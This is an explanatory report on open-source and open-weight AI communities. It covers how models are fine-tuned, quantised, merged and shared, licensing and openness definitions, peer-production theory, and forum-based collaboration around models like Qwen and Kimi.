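# Open-source AI communities: how they work, whom they empower, and how they compare with closed laboratories

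## Open models, closed models and who builds on them

Open-source AI communities are loose networks of developers who download AI models published by others, change them, and publish the results. Most members share no employer. Some work for companies or universities, and many contribute in their spare time. The communities depend on the organisations, mostly companies, that train the original models and choose to give them away. Other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep their strongest models on their own computers and sell access. How much an outsider can do with a model depends on which of its parts the developer publishes.

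### Weights, and what it costs to make or change them

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions that turns a text into a prediction of what comes next. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, also called parameters. Developers start with random weights, run text through the network, and adjust each weight to make the correct next word more probable. After enough text, the weights encode grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning. They are stored in a file, which can run to several hundred gigabytes for a model with hundreds of billions of weights, according to aicentral's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. Anyone who has the file, the code to run it and enough hardware can run their own copy of the model.

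Pre-training is the first and longest stage of this process, in which the network learns from a very large body of general text. It produces the base model, from which others make their versions, and it is the expensive part. Public cost figures are scarce. Kimi K2, a 2025 model with a trillion weights from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, reportedly cost about $4.6 million to train. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* relays that figure from CNBC, which relied on an unnamed source. Such figures usually count computer time for the final run and leave out salaries, failed experiments and the purchase of chips, so it is safer to treat the number as a minimum.

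Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, such as legal contracts or conversations in Swahili. Adjusting every weight of a large model is still expensive, so many people use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. Suppose one layer of the network has a table W of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two smaller tables, B (4,096 by 8) and A (8 by 4,096). Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the layer can compute with W + BA. Only 65,536 numbers need training, about 0.4 per cent as many as in W. aicentral estimates that methods of this kind let an organisation adapt a general model in hours on a single high-end GPU, the type of chip on which most AI runs.

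Quantisation stores each of a model's weights in fewer bits, so the model needs less hardware to run. The simplest form rounds every weight, which loses some accuracy but requires no training. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights, which take up about 2.2 terabytes at 16 bits each and roughly a quarter of that at 4 bits. Amazon published the model in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions, and Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* lists their minimum hardware as sixteen, eight and four GPUs respectively.

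In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student gains much of the teacher's skill without repeating its training, so the developer pays for the teacher's answers and a comparatively short training run. Distillation is also the most contested of the techniques, because the teacher may be a closed model whose owner forbids it. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a widespread belief that Chinese laboratories owe much of their progress to distilling Western models, though several of those laboratories deny it.

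A derivative is a model made by changing, compressing or combining existing ones. Its maker can spend very little, because somebody else has already paid for the pre-training.

### From a paid service to full open source

"Open" covers several different arrangements. Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, has proposed a six-step gradient from fully closed to fully open. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) presents it alongside three other frameworks. Four steps are enough for most purposes.

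| Degree | What an outsider gets | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | Answers, through the owner's service | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Open weights with conditions | The weights, with limits on some uses or users | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Llama |
| Open weights, permissive licence | The weights, for almost any use | gpt-oss, Gemma 4 |
| Open-source AI | Weights, training code and a full account of the data | Pythia, OLMo |

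The conditions in the second row can matter a lot to a business. Moonshot lets anyone use, modify and redistribute Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a company that offers the model to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement, and very large products must display the model's name, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Longpre and colleagues, in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), found that models under unrestricted licences were losing their share of downloads, mostly to models whose licences include an acceptable-use policy.

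The last row has a formal standard. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that has long maintained the definition of open-source software, announced a definition for AI on 28 October 2024, the day before the public meeting described in *OSI board AMA at All Things Open* (Brockmeier, 2024). Under this definition, an AI system is open source if people may use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To allow this, the developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and what the definition calls "data information". The data information must be detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". It must describe all the training data, including where it came from and how the developer filtered it, and list where to get any data that is public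 or for sale.

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* does not require developers to release all their training data. A hospital that trains a model on patient records can withhold the records as long as it describes them. The Initiative defends this by arguing that the law often permits training on data but not sharing it, and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. The aim is to let a stranger fork the system, meaning copy it and develop it in a new direction, with the knowledge the original developers had. Bruce Schneier rejects the compromise in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*. He argues that a neural network's training data is its source code, so a definition that allows secret data makes no sense. The Initiative answers that people who modify a trained model mostly do not work from the raw data.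 That is a fair description of fine-tuning, but it is much less helpful to an auditor who wants to know why a model behaves as it does.

Few developers meet even this definition, which Schneier considers too weak. When volunteers tested models against it, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. The Initiative stresses that these results were not certifications. Two years later, the September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires. This finding is more believable because it is unfavorable to the open models Mozilla campaigns for. However, it covers only prominent releases, and Mozilla's introduction praises a Swiss public consortium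 that released weights, data and training code together.

A yes-or-no definition of openness handles partial disclosures badly. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, 2024) offers a graded scale instead. According to the summary in *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026), the framework lists 17 components of a model's development and sorts releases into three classes. The lowest class, Open Model, covers weights and documentation. Open Tooling adds the code, and Open Science adds the data. The framework is meant to expose "openwashing", the practice of advertising a model as open source while withholding most of what the term implies.

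### Who takes part

The companies at the start of the chain, which pay for pre-training, have mostly commercial motives. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports how the research firm RedMonk classifies them. IBM sells consulting and software around its Granite models, Nvidia wants people to buy its chips, and Alibaba and Google use their models to draw customers to their cloud services. Start-ups such as Moonshot and DeepSeek have no such second business, and RedMonk considers their prospects uncertain, although the Chinese state supports them, partly through a fund of about $8 billion. Companies can also move away from open releases, as Meta did in April 2026 when it released Muse Spark as a closed model after years as the best-known publisher of open weights.

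Most publishers put their files on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models and data sets for anyone to download. Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users, more than 2 million public models and over 500,000 public data sets at the end of 2025. About half of the models have fewer than 200 downloads, while the 200 most popular, 0.01 per cent of the total, account for 49.6 per cent of all downloads.

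Tool developers write the software that turns a model file into a working system. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that vLLM and SGLang are the most popular programs for running open-weight models on servers. Amazon had Ergo working with both on the day of release. Without such tools, each new model would need its own software before anyone outside the company could use it.

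Other developers make derivatives of existing models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which traces family trees among 1.86 million models, gives IBM's Granite 3.1 as a typical small family, with eighteen direct descendants, five of them fine-tuned and thirteen quantised. Hugging Face counted far more for the largest sources in August 2026, with 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's, according to Constellation Research. The third-largest source was Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised copies and versions ready for fine-tuning. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen has more than 300,000 derivatives. Different counting methods may explain part of the gap. In March, Hugging Face had found 113,000 Qwen derivatives by a strict count and over 200,000 when it included every model tagged Qwen.

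In Longpre and colleagues' data, developers with no company or institution behind them accounted for 17 per cent of downloads before 2022 and 39 per cent in 2025, while industry's share fell from around 70 per cent to roughly 37. This is a large shift of power to individuals in distribution, but much of what they publish is a smaller or adapted copy of a company's model. For example, a download of someone's 4-bit version of Qwen counts towards the individuals' share, though Alibaba pre-trained the model.

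Users are the largest group and the hardest to describe. In a survey of about 1,400 developers that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, 79 per cent used open models, 71 per cent used closed ones and half used both. Price is a common reason for using open models. In Axios's *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Many users of open models never handle the model weights themselves. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes even in 4-bit form, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists 64 or more accelerator chips, as Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes. People who want a model of that size usually rent it from a company that runs it for them,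 as they would a closed model, but they can choose among hosts.

### A short history

OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 but not those of its much larger successor, GPT-3. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who had met on a chat server, set out to build a public equivalent of GPT-3. It released GPT-Neo in March 2021 and GPT-J that June, both far smaller than GPT-3. BLOOM, a project by volunteers and academics, followed in 2022. LLaMA then drew large numbers of people to open models. Meta offered it to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody leaked it to the public about a week later. That July, Meta released Llama 2 and allowed most commercial use of it. Llama 2 was still weak for its time. SemiAnalysis gives it 39.9 points on a composite of four tests, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The French company Mistral released Mixtral in December 2023, and Meta released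 Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, in July 2024.

The centre of activity then moved to China. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, only four months after OpenAI had announced its first model of that type. Nvidia's share price fell by almost 20 per cent a few days later (Understanding AI, *The best Chinese open-weight models*), and other Chinese companies hurried to publish weights of their own. Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to over 100 in 2025. By September 2025 Qwen had overtaken Llama as the most downloaded family of language models, and developers were building 63 per cent of new fine-tuned models on Chinese base models, according to a Stanford analysis reported in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion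 weights, it was by far the largest open-weight model to date, almost twice the size of DeepSeek-V4 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Within days the White House was hinting that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive publicised an open letter against restrictions, and by the end of that week 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, had signed it.

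In early December 2026 the leading open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November. It scores 47 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 65 for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2. Most estimates put the lag at some months. Kimi's closest American rival is Amazon's Ergo. By Amazon's (2026) own measurements, Kimi leads by 77.9 to 74.2 on the coding test DeepSWE, while Ergo leads by 65.4 to 58.6 on tasks drawn from Amazon's businesses, where an advantage is perhaps to be expected. Amazon's comparison also includes GLM 5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, Mistral Large 4, Inkling 2 Small from the American start-up Thinking Machines, and Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model from Meta. Another leading open-weight model is Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion weights and a licence that restricts commercial use. In the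 blind user votes that IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported for the last week of November, Qwen ranked 26th overall, one place above Kimi K3.1 Pro and four below the older Kimi K3, though the three scores were too close to separate. Closed models held all of the top ten places.

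## What distributed collaborative autonomy means

Most people who make derivatives of Qwen or Kimi do not work for Alibaba or Moonshot, and few of them work for each other. "Distributed collaborative autonomy" is one possible name for how they work. It is not an established term, so it needs a definition. A workable one has three conditions:

- people choose their own tasks;
- they need nobody's permission to copy the work and change it;
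- they reuse each other's results.

Someone who chooses tasks and copies freely but shares nothing is independent but works alone. Work becomes collaborative when others reuse it, even if the people involved have never exchanged a message. For example, one developer fine-tunes a model, a second quantises the result, and a third builds an application on the quantised copy.

### How it differs from related ideas

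Openness concerns what a developer publishes and on what terms. It allows others to build on a model, but they may not, and many published models attract few downloads. People can also collaborate on something that is not open. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, writing in 2026, recalls that the Unix operating system succeeded as a collaborative project although AT&T offered it under a proprietary licence. The programmers who worked on it depended on AT&T's consent.

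A project can decentralise its work, its computers or its decisions. A company can spread a training run over several data centres and still make every decision in one office. Most makers of derivatives, by contrast, decide for themselves what to make but keep their files on one company's website.

Distributed collaborative autonomy also differs from democratic self-government. Kostakis and Tympas (2025) argue in *AI as commons* that the people who use and contribute to AI systems should own them and govern them democratically. In a democracy, a majority can bind a minority, whereas under distributed collaborative autonomy someone who disagrees can take a copy and carry on elsewhere without a vote. *Socialization in Open Technical Communities* (Reagle, 2003) includes both good governance and the freedom to leave in its criteria for an open community. It asks for transparent rules and for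 leadership based on merit or representation, but it treats the freedom to take the product and leave as the most important criterion.

In this report, "collaborative autonomy" refers to the autonomy of the people who build AI systems, whereas in robotics it usually refers to drones or vehicles that coordinate with each other under little human control.

### Raymond's bazaar

The theory behind the definition comes from software development. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (Raymond, 1997) contrasts two ways of writing programs. In the cathedral style, a small group works in private and releases a polished version every six months or less often. In the bazaar style, a coordinator constantly publishes unfinished versions and accepts improvements from anyone. Raymond based the bazaar style on Linux, the operating-system kernel that Linus Torvalds began in 1991. Early on, Torvalds sometimes released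 more than one new version in a day (chapter *Release Early, Release Often*).

The software engineer Fred Brooks argued that the amount of communication a project needs rises with the square of the number of developers, while the work done rises only in proportion to it. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk, and a hundred people form 4,950. Raymond replied that people who look for bugs must communicate with the coordinator but hardly at all with each other, so a hundred of them need only about a hundred links. This works for tasks that can be split up in this way, such as debugging or trying out many small improvements, but not for agreeing on a basic design.

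Raymond tried the method on his own email program, fetchmail, which had attracted about 800 contributors by 2000. This showed that someone other than Torvalds could run a bazaar project. It is weak evidence that the bazaar method is better, because nobody built a cathedral version of fetchmail for comparison.

Raymond also thought it very hard to start a project in bazaar style, a limit that matters a great deal for AI. A leader needs what *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* calls a "plausible promise", a program that already runs, however badly, and convinces others it could become good. Torvalds took his design from Unix, and Raymond started from an older program called popclient. Internal Microsoft memos known as the Halloween Documents went further, describing Linux as "chasing taillights", able to catch up with existing software but not to move beyond it without massive management. In a later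 revision on the Linux news site LWN, Raymond rejected this as factually wrong and gave the text editor Emacs as a counterexample.

A newly released base model is an unusually strong "plausible promise" because it works on the first day. If Raymond was right, we would expect many volunteers to improve such models but few to create them.

### Benkler's conditions and von Hippel's user networks

*Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm* (Benkler, 2002) tried to explain why this kind of work exists. Economists had mostly recognised two ways to organise production. People decide what to do based on prices in a market and on managers' instructions in a firm. Both methods require somebody to describe workers and tasks well enough to price or assign them, which loses much of the information. Benkler, a law professor, identified a third method, commons-based peer production, in which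 people look over a large stock of shared material and pick the tasks that suit them. They know more about their own skills, interests and free time than any manager does, but some misjudge themselves, so the project needs a way to filter out bad work.

Whether this can succeed depends on three properties of the project. It must be modular, meaning that people can produce its parts independently and at different times. Most of the parts must be small, so that people with little spare time can contribute. Finally, integration, which includes checking and assembling the contributions, must take little effort. Benkler's example of a project with all three properties is NASA's Clickworkers, in which tens of thousands of people mapped craters on Mars in sessions of about five minutes. Software averaged their markings, so a careless volunteer did little damage. A novel is a bad candidate, because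 chapters by different people tend not to fit together.

Benkler thought peer production had become practical because ordinary people now owned the necessary equipment, which for writing software or an encyclopedia was a desktop computer. In his view, this left human creativity as the main scarce resource. He did not claim that peer production always beats firms and markets.

In *Open source projects as horizontal innovation networks* (2002), the MIT economist Eric von Hippel defines a user as a person or firm that benefits from an invention by using it, and a manufacturer as one that benefits by selling it. Users often know things about their own needs that are hard to explain to a manufacturer, so it can be easier for them to solve the problem themselves. In the surveys he collected, about 10 to 38 per cent of users had developed or modified a product for their own use. Several samples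 consisted of expert users or conference attendees, so the share among ordinary users is probably lower.

Such users can do without manufacturers when some of them have reason to innovate, some have reason to reveal what they made, and the results spread cheaply enough to compete with commercial products. The web server Apache met all three conditions. When the developer of an earlier server program left his job in 1994, eight of its users collected the existing fixes and carried on. By 2002 their program ran about 60 per cent of websites. High-performance windsurfing met only the first two conditions. In 1978, surfers in Hawaii fitted foot straps to their boards so that they could jump waves without losing the board, and others copied them within days. But boards cost money to make and ship, so commercial manufacturers ended up supplying most of the market.

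Users can have good reasons to give their inventions away. Many could not easily sell or license them, and publishing them may bring a reputation or improvements from other people. Rivalry discourages sharing, and von Hippel cites a study of four sports communities in which inventors in the more competitive sports were less willing to share.

### The right to fork, and its price

Volunteers need some protection against a leader who ignores them or takes over their work. In open source, they can fork the project, which means copying its code and developing the copy separately. In the chapter *Social and Political Infrastructure* of his handbook on running open-source projects, Karl Fogel imagines a ruler whose subjects can copy her entire territory and move to the copy. She would govern more carefully than a ruler whose subjects had nowhere else to go. Torvalds has the last word on Linux because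 the other developers choose to defer to him, and they could stop. Leaders know this and usually compromise before anyone leaves, so the threat of a fork matters more than the rare forks that happen.

Fogel calls these rare cases hard forks, in which a group breaks away for good. Programmers also use "fork" for the routine practice of copying a project, making a change, and offering the change back.

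Copying the code is free, but it doesn't transfer the project's developers, users, name or bank account. Fogel's chapter *Forks* warns that most hard forks fail. It also says that if one company employs much of the team, those developers are unlikely to join a fork their employer opposes, even if they privately agree with it. The right to fork is therefore more useful to a respected group with money than to a single unhappy volunteer.

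Some groups have used the right to fork successfully. In the 1990s the company Cygnus disagreed with the maintainers of GCC, a widely used compiler, and started a fork called EGCS that accepted improvements faster. Major distributors switched to it, and the GCC maintainers eventually adopted its code as their own. *Code Forking, Governance, and Sustainability in Open Source Software* (Nyman and Lindman, 2013) describes two forks by developers who distrusted the people in charge. Michael Widenius, the original developer of the database MySQL, forked it as MariaDB around the time Oracle acquired the company that owned MySQL. In 2010 long-standing contributors to OpenOffice left to start LibreOffice. Such splits may have become less common. Asparouhova, a writer on open source, suggests that large communities have settled down and that small projects have more substitutes, though she still sees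 the right to fork as an implied threat that keeps leaders in check.

The threat is much weaker against a company that trains AI models. Torvalds needs his contributors because they do most of the work. If every hobbyist who modifies Kimi left, Moonshot would lose some publicity and useful tools, but its staff would still train the next model. Forking does protect what people already have. After Meta's move to a closed model, anyone with a copy of Llama could keep using and changing it. But to keep developing a full successor, as Widenius did, they would need the money for pre-training.

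### Whether a trained model meets Benkler's conditions

Programmers make source code modular by dividing it into files and functions with agreed inputs and outputs, so one person can rewrite the part that reads email addresses while another works on passwords. A model's weights have no such divisions. Training adjusts them together, and a skill or a fact is usually spread over many of them.

Separate changes to a model's weights can interfere with each other. In a simple network, each unit adds up its inputs and passes the total on only if it is above zero. Suppose a unit's total is −1 for a certain text, and two hobbyists independently fine-tune the model in ways that each raise the total by 0.6. With either change alone, the total is −0.4 and the unit passes on nothing. With both, the total is 0.2, and the later layers receive a signal that neither hobbyist saw in testing. Large models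 have a huge number of units in many layers, so although developers do combine fine-tuned models, sometimes with good results, they have to run the combination to find out what it does. Changes to code can also conflict, but those conflicts are easier to contain and trace.

The material around the weights is far more modular. It includes training data, test questions, and the harness, which is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and carries out its actions. O'Reilly quotes the engineer Addy Osmani, who says that almost nobody he works with changes weights, but they rewrite the harness constantly. Osmani is describing only the people he works with, and the thousands of fine-tuned models on Hugging Face show that other people do change weights. His experience still fits O'Reilly's argument that participation depends more on a modular design than on a licence. O'Reilly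 points to OpenOffice, which was open but built in one block and never attracted much of a community. But Nyman and Lindman report that LibreOffice, which inherited the code, became a sustainable community. Better leadership may have made up for a difficult design.

Whether the tasks are small enough depends on the stage. A volunteer can record a sentence or correct a label in a minute. Fine-tuning with LoRA is a larger job, but a keen hobbyist can still do it. Pre-training is a single enormous job, and Benkler's assumption about equipment doesn't hold for it. He argued that even a very expensive project is possible if enough people each give a little, but he was thinking of people's time. A desktop computer contributes very little to a training run that costs millions of dollars. Some groups are trying to get around this by pooling many separate computers.

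Trained models meet the integration condition least well. A maintainer can read a twenty-line change to a program and reject it if a line is wrong, but a reviewer has nothing comparable to read when a model is fine-tuned. Even a small LoRA update alters the effect of a whole table of weights, and the only practical check is to run the model on many tests, which may miss a fault. Hobbyists also have no established way to return their improvements to the parent model.

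Communities of model-makers avoid much of this coordination by publishing thousands of separate versions instead of combining their work into one. Users pick the versions they like, and other developers start from those. This is distributed iteration, in which people make many parallel attempts at improvement and reuse each other's published results. However, an improvement in one branch may never reach another.

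Benkler's theory therefore suits the tools and data sets better than the models. Von Hippel's fits derivatives better, because users make what they need and then reveal it, and copying a file is cheap. Base models are more like windsurfing boards, which users can redesign but manufacturers have the factories to produce.

### Four cases

A Linux contributor chooses a problem, copies the kernel, changes it and sends the change to a maintainer, who may refuse it. The maintainer controls only the official version, though Benkler describes the process as hierarchical review. Anyone may run or publish a different version, which is why hundreds of Linux distributions exist. Linux therefore meets the definition, although many kernel developers are employees whose companies tell them what to work on. In their case the company chooses freely, and no single manager directs all the companies.

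Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected 310 hours of recordings from 2,500 people in ten days and used them to train a model of the Māori language. Kostakis and Tympas present the project as a good example of community control, and it may well be one, but it does not meet the definition of distributed collaborative autonomy. The volunteers chose whether to take part, but the organisation set the task and trained the model. It also wrote a licence that limits what outsiders can do with the data, to stop them from using it against the community. A community that has lost control of its language before may reasonably value this protection above everyone's freedom to copy. Volunteer training projects with more generous terms, such as BLOOM, still have to agree on a single training run.

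**Hobbyists who modify a company's weights** have distributed collaborative autonomy over the derivatives but none over the supply of new base models. Alibaba alone decides what data Qwen learns from, how large it is and when to release it. After release, hobbyists choose their own projects, change the weights without asking and build on each other's versions, within the terms of the licence. Most of the activity around open-weight models is of this kind.

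**A lone user who never publishes.** Someone who fine-tunes a model at home for private use chooses the task and needs no permission. Open-source software has always allowed this. Nyman and Lindman note that the duty to share source code comes with distributing a program, not with modifying it. Private modification is also common. Von Hippel cites a study of Australian libraries that had not shared 17 of the 39 modifications they made to their catalogue software. Private users do no harm to the people whose work they copy, because it remains available to everyone else, but they are not collaborating. If every developer behaved this way, each could still work on the models already released, but nobody could build on anyone else's improvements.

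## How a community improves a released model

Few people can run a large model in the form its developer releases. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits (two bytes) each takes up 140 GB, several times the memory of any graphics card sold for home computers. So although nobody assigns the work and its stages overlap, the first people to work on a new model usually convert and compress it. Others test the compressed copies, fine-tune the model for their own purposes, merge the fine-tuned versions, and complain about whatever doesn't work.

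### Conversion and quantisation

Many people who run models at home use llama.cpp, a free program that volunteers maintain. It works on ordinary processors as well as graphics cards. It needs the weights in a format called GGUF, which also holds the information a program needs to load them. Converting a model to GGUF only repackages it, while quantisation reduces the memory it needs. At 4 bits per weight, the 70-billion-weight model takes 35 GB instead of 140 GB.

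*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) explains how llama.cpp rounds weights. Its simplest 4-bit format divides the weights into blocks of 32 and stores one scale for each block and a whole number from −8 to 7 for each weight. If the weight furthest from zero in a block is −0.8, the scale is 0.1, and a weight of 0.34 is stored as 3, which the program reads back as 0.3. Because every block has its own scale, an unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser only for the other 31 weights in its block. Each 16-bit scale adds half a bit per weight, so the model takes up about 39 GB in practice.

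Each bit removed doubles the gap between the available values, which roughly quadruples the average squared error. Kurt compressed a Llama model with 8 billion weights in 13 ways and tested each version. The smallest 3-bit version shrank the file from 15 GB to 3.4 GB. Its score on school maths problems fell from 77.6 to 68.3, but its score on a common-sense test fell only from 72.5 to 71.9. Testing only common sense would have made this version look nearly as good as the original. A slightly larger 3-bit format recovered more than half of the loss in maths.

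Volunteers designed these formats through bug reports and proposed code changes, and Kurt notes that advice on which to use has been mostly anecdotal. People therefore tend to discover faults while using the models. Willison (2026) followed a developer who had compressed parts of a large Qwen model to 2 bits and found that it could no longer call tools, which means writing the structured requests that get other software to act. A 4-bit version fixed the problem. It took up 209 GB and produced about four tokens (words or pieces of words) per second.

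### The arithmetic of a small contribution

LoRA, described earlier, makes fine-tuning affordable by training two thin tables of numbers beside each table of weights. If the full table has d by k weights, the thin ones hold r(d + k) numbers in total. The person doing the training picks r, the rank, which was 8 in the earlier example. At rank 16, a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights requires training 131,072 numbers instead of 16,777,216, or one for every 128. A higher rank allows more varied changes but requires training proportionally more numbers.

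One of the thin tables usually starts at zero, as *BaLoRA* (2026) describes. The product of the two is then also zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. After training, the developer can permanently add the product to the original table, and the adapted model runs as fast as the original. Alternatively, the developer can publish only the thin tables. At 16 bits per number, the pair in this example takes up about 0.26 MB, compared with 34 MB for the full table, so people who already have the base model can exchange adaptations as small files.

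*LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports that LoRA cut the number of trained weights in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000 but the memory needed for training only by a factor of three. Memory fell less because the computer still has to hold all the frozen weights. LoRA only removes the working data that training would otherwise keep for those weights, such as running averages of recent changes. In the paper's tests, which went up to GPT-3, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning in quality. Hobbyists can also shrink the frozen weights by quantising them to 4 bits and then train a LoRA on top, a combination known as QLoRA. The 70-billion-weight model then needs about 35 GB plus working space, which fits on a single professional graphics card.

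### Merging

Fine-tuning leaves a community with many versions of the same model, each good at something different. Merging combines them by arithmetic on the weights, without any further training. The oldest of the common methods, task arithmetic, first subtracts the base model's weights from those of each fine-tuned version, which isolates what the fine-tuning changed. It then adds the changes to the base model:

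merged weights = W₀ + λ(α₁ΔW₁ + α₂ΔW₂ + …), where ΔWᵢ = Wᵢ − W₀

W₀ stands for the base model's weights and Wᵢ for those of the i-th fine-tuned version. Each α sets how much one version counts, and λ scales the total. A negative α subtracts a version's changes, which developers can use to deliberately make a model worse at something.

A single weight might be 0.50 in the base model. Fine-tuning separate copies of the model raises it to 0.58 for law, raises it to 0.55 for medicine, and lowers it to 0.46 for poetry. The changes are +0.08, +0.05 and −0.04. With every α and λ set to 1, they add up to +0.09, so the merged weight is 0.59. The same calculation applies to every weight in the model. Merging this way only makes sense if all the versions come from the same base, because two models trained separately may store the same skill in different places.

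In this example, the poetry version changes the weight in the opposite direction from the other two, so the merged weight is wrong for poetry. Several newer methods try to reduce these conflicts. TIES discards the smallest changes, takes a vote on whether each weight should go up or down, and leaves out changes in the other direction. Here it would drop the −0.04 and average the rest over the three versions, giving (0.08 + 0.05) / 3, or about +0.043. DARE deletes a random share of each version's changes and enlarges the rest. If it deletes 90 per cent, it multiplies the remaining changes by ten, which keeps the total change about the same but leaves fewer changes to conflict.

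*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested merging under conditions close to a hobbyist's. The study used four base models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions of each, whose makers had never planned to combine them. It merged 2 to 12 versions at a time, with 15 random selections for most group sizes, and ran the merged models through 16 standard tests. Only task arithmetic reliably produced a model better than both the base and every version that went into it, and its average gain was mostly below 1 per cent.

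TIES stayed close to the base model in these tests, which may be partly because of the settings. For TIES, Hitit and colleagues kept only the largest tenth of the changes and set λ to 0.1, while for task arithmetic they set λ to 1. With these values of λ, the weight in the example would move by about 0.004 under TIES and by 0.09 under task arithmetic.

Merging works better when people choose models that suit each other. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), merged models keep their parents' skills most consistently when the parents are similar in size and their tasks are related. *Merge and Conquer* (2026) combines a model that already follows instructions with weights trained on another language. A hobbyist who picks versions without such a plan should expect little from any one merge, but merging takes very little computing, so people can try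 dozens of combinations and keep the best.

### Complaint and correction on r/LocalLLaMA

Much of the effort to find out which of these versions work happens in public discussion. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied one of the largest venues, the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023, just after the first LLaMA model appeared, to the end of January 2025. Software sorted the posts into 56 topics, of which the researchers judged 23 relevant. One researcher then read and coded heavily discussed threads from these topics by hand. The paper gives two sizes for this sample, 134 posts with 2,270 comments in one place and 124 posts with 14,813 comments in another. The median participant in the sample wrote one comment.

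Lee and colleagues found a recurring cycle that begins when a member posts something useful but incomplete, such as a fine-tuned model in only one size, a compressed model without any quality tests, or an impressive application without its code. Others point out what is missing, sometimes bluntly. They accuse people of picking only tests the model does well on, or report that a celebrated model failed on their own questions. They also suggest remedies and praise those who supply them. The original poster or someone else then fills the gap and posts the result, which may also be incomplete.

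The maker of WizardVicunaLM released one fine-tuned model along with the training method, but couldn't afford to train larger ones. After commenters asked for other sizes, several members donated computer time, trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights, and shared them in various quantised formats. Members also worked together to test quantisation. One person compared a model at several levels of compression, and others added measurements at 8, 6, 5 and 4 bits until the group had more data than any of them would have gathered alone.

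Complaints also led to changes in the shared tools. Updates to the programs that run models kept breaking people's existing files, because the older file format, GGML, had to change whenever the software did. Users supported GGUF as a stable replacement. One experienced member, still unhappy with the instability, forked llama.cpp to make KoboldCpp, a version that put reliability first. In another thread, people complained that nobody was measuring the quality of systems that look up documents before answering. A contributor responded with AutoRAG, a toolkit for building and evaluating such systems.

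File formats and tools last longer than models. A good fine-tuned version of Llama 2 lost most of its value when Llama 3 came out, whereas llama.cpp works with both. Lee and colleagues think volunteers spend too much effort fixing problems that model developers could have prevented, and urge developers to make new models work with the popular tools at release.

Because the researchers chose the busiest threads, their sample includes hardly any contributions that nobody answered. The sample shows well how the cycle runs once it starts, but it can't show how often a half-finished model attracts help.

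### Why parallel attempts help, and when they don't

Most attempts to improve a model fail, so a large community has an advantage because it can make more of them. If each independent attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87 per cent. A team that makes only ten attempts has an 18 per cent chance. If whoever succeeds publishes the result, the rest of the community can use it too.

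The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If 100 people unknowingly make the same ten attempts, with ten people on each, the chance of at least one success falls back to 18 per cent. A shared assumption can also lower the chance. Suppose all 100 believe that a certain kind of training data will help. If they are wrong, every attempt fails, and if they are right, each has a 4 per cent chance of success. If the belief is equally likely to be right or wrong, each person still has a 2 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one success drops to 49 per cent. Adding another thousand people with the same belief could not raise it above 50 per cent.

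When people publish failed attempts, others can avoid repeating them. Publishing successes has a less obvious drawback, because it leads everyone to start from the same place and think about the problem in the same way.

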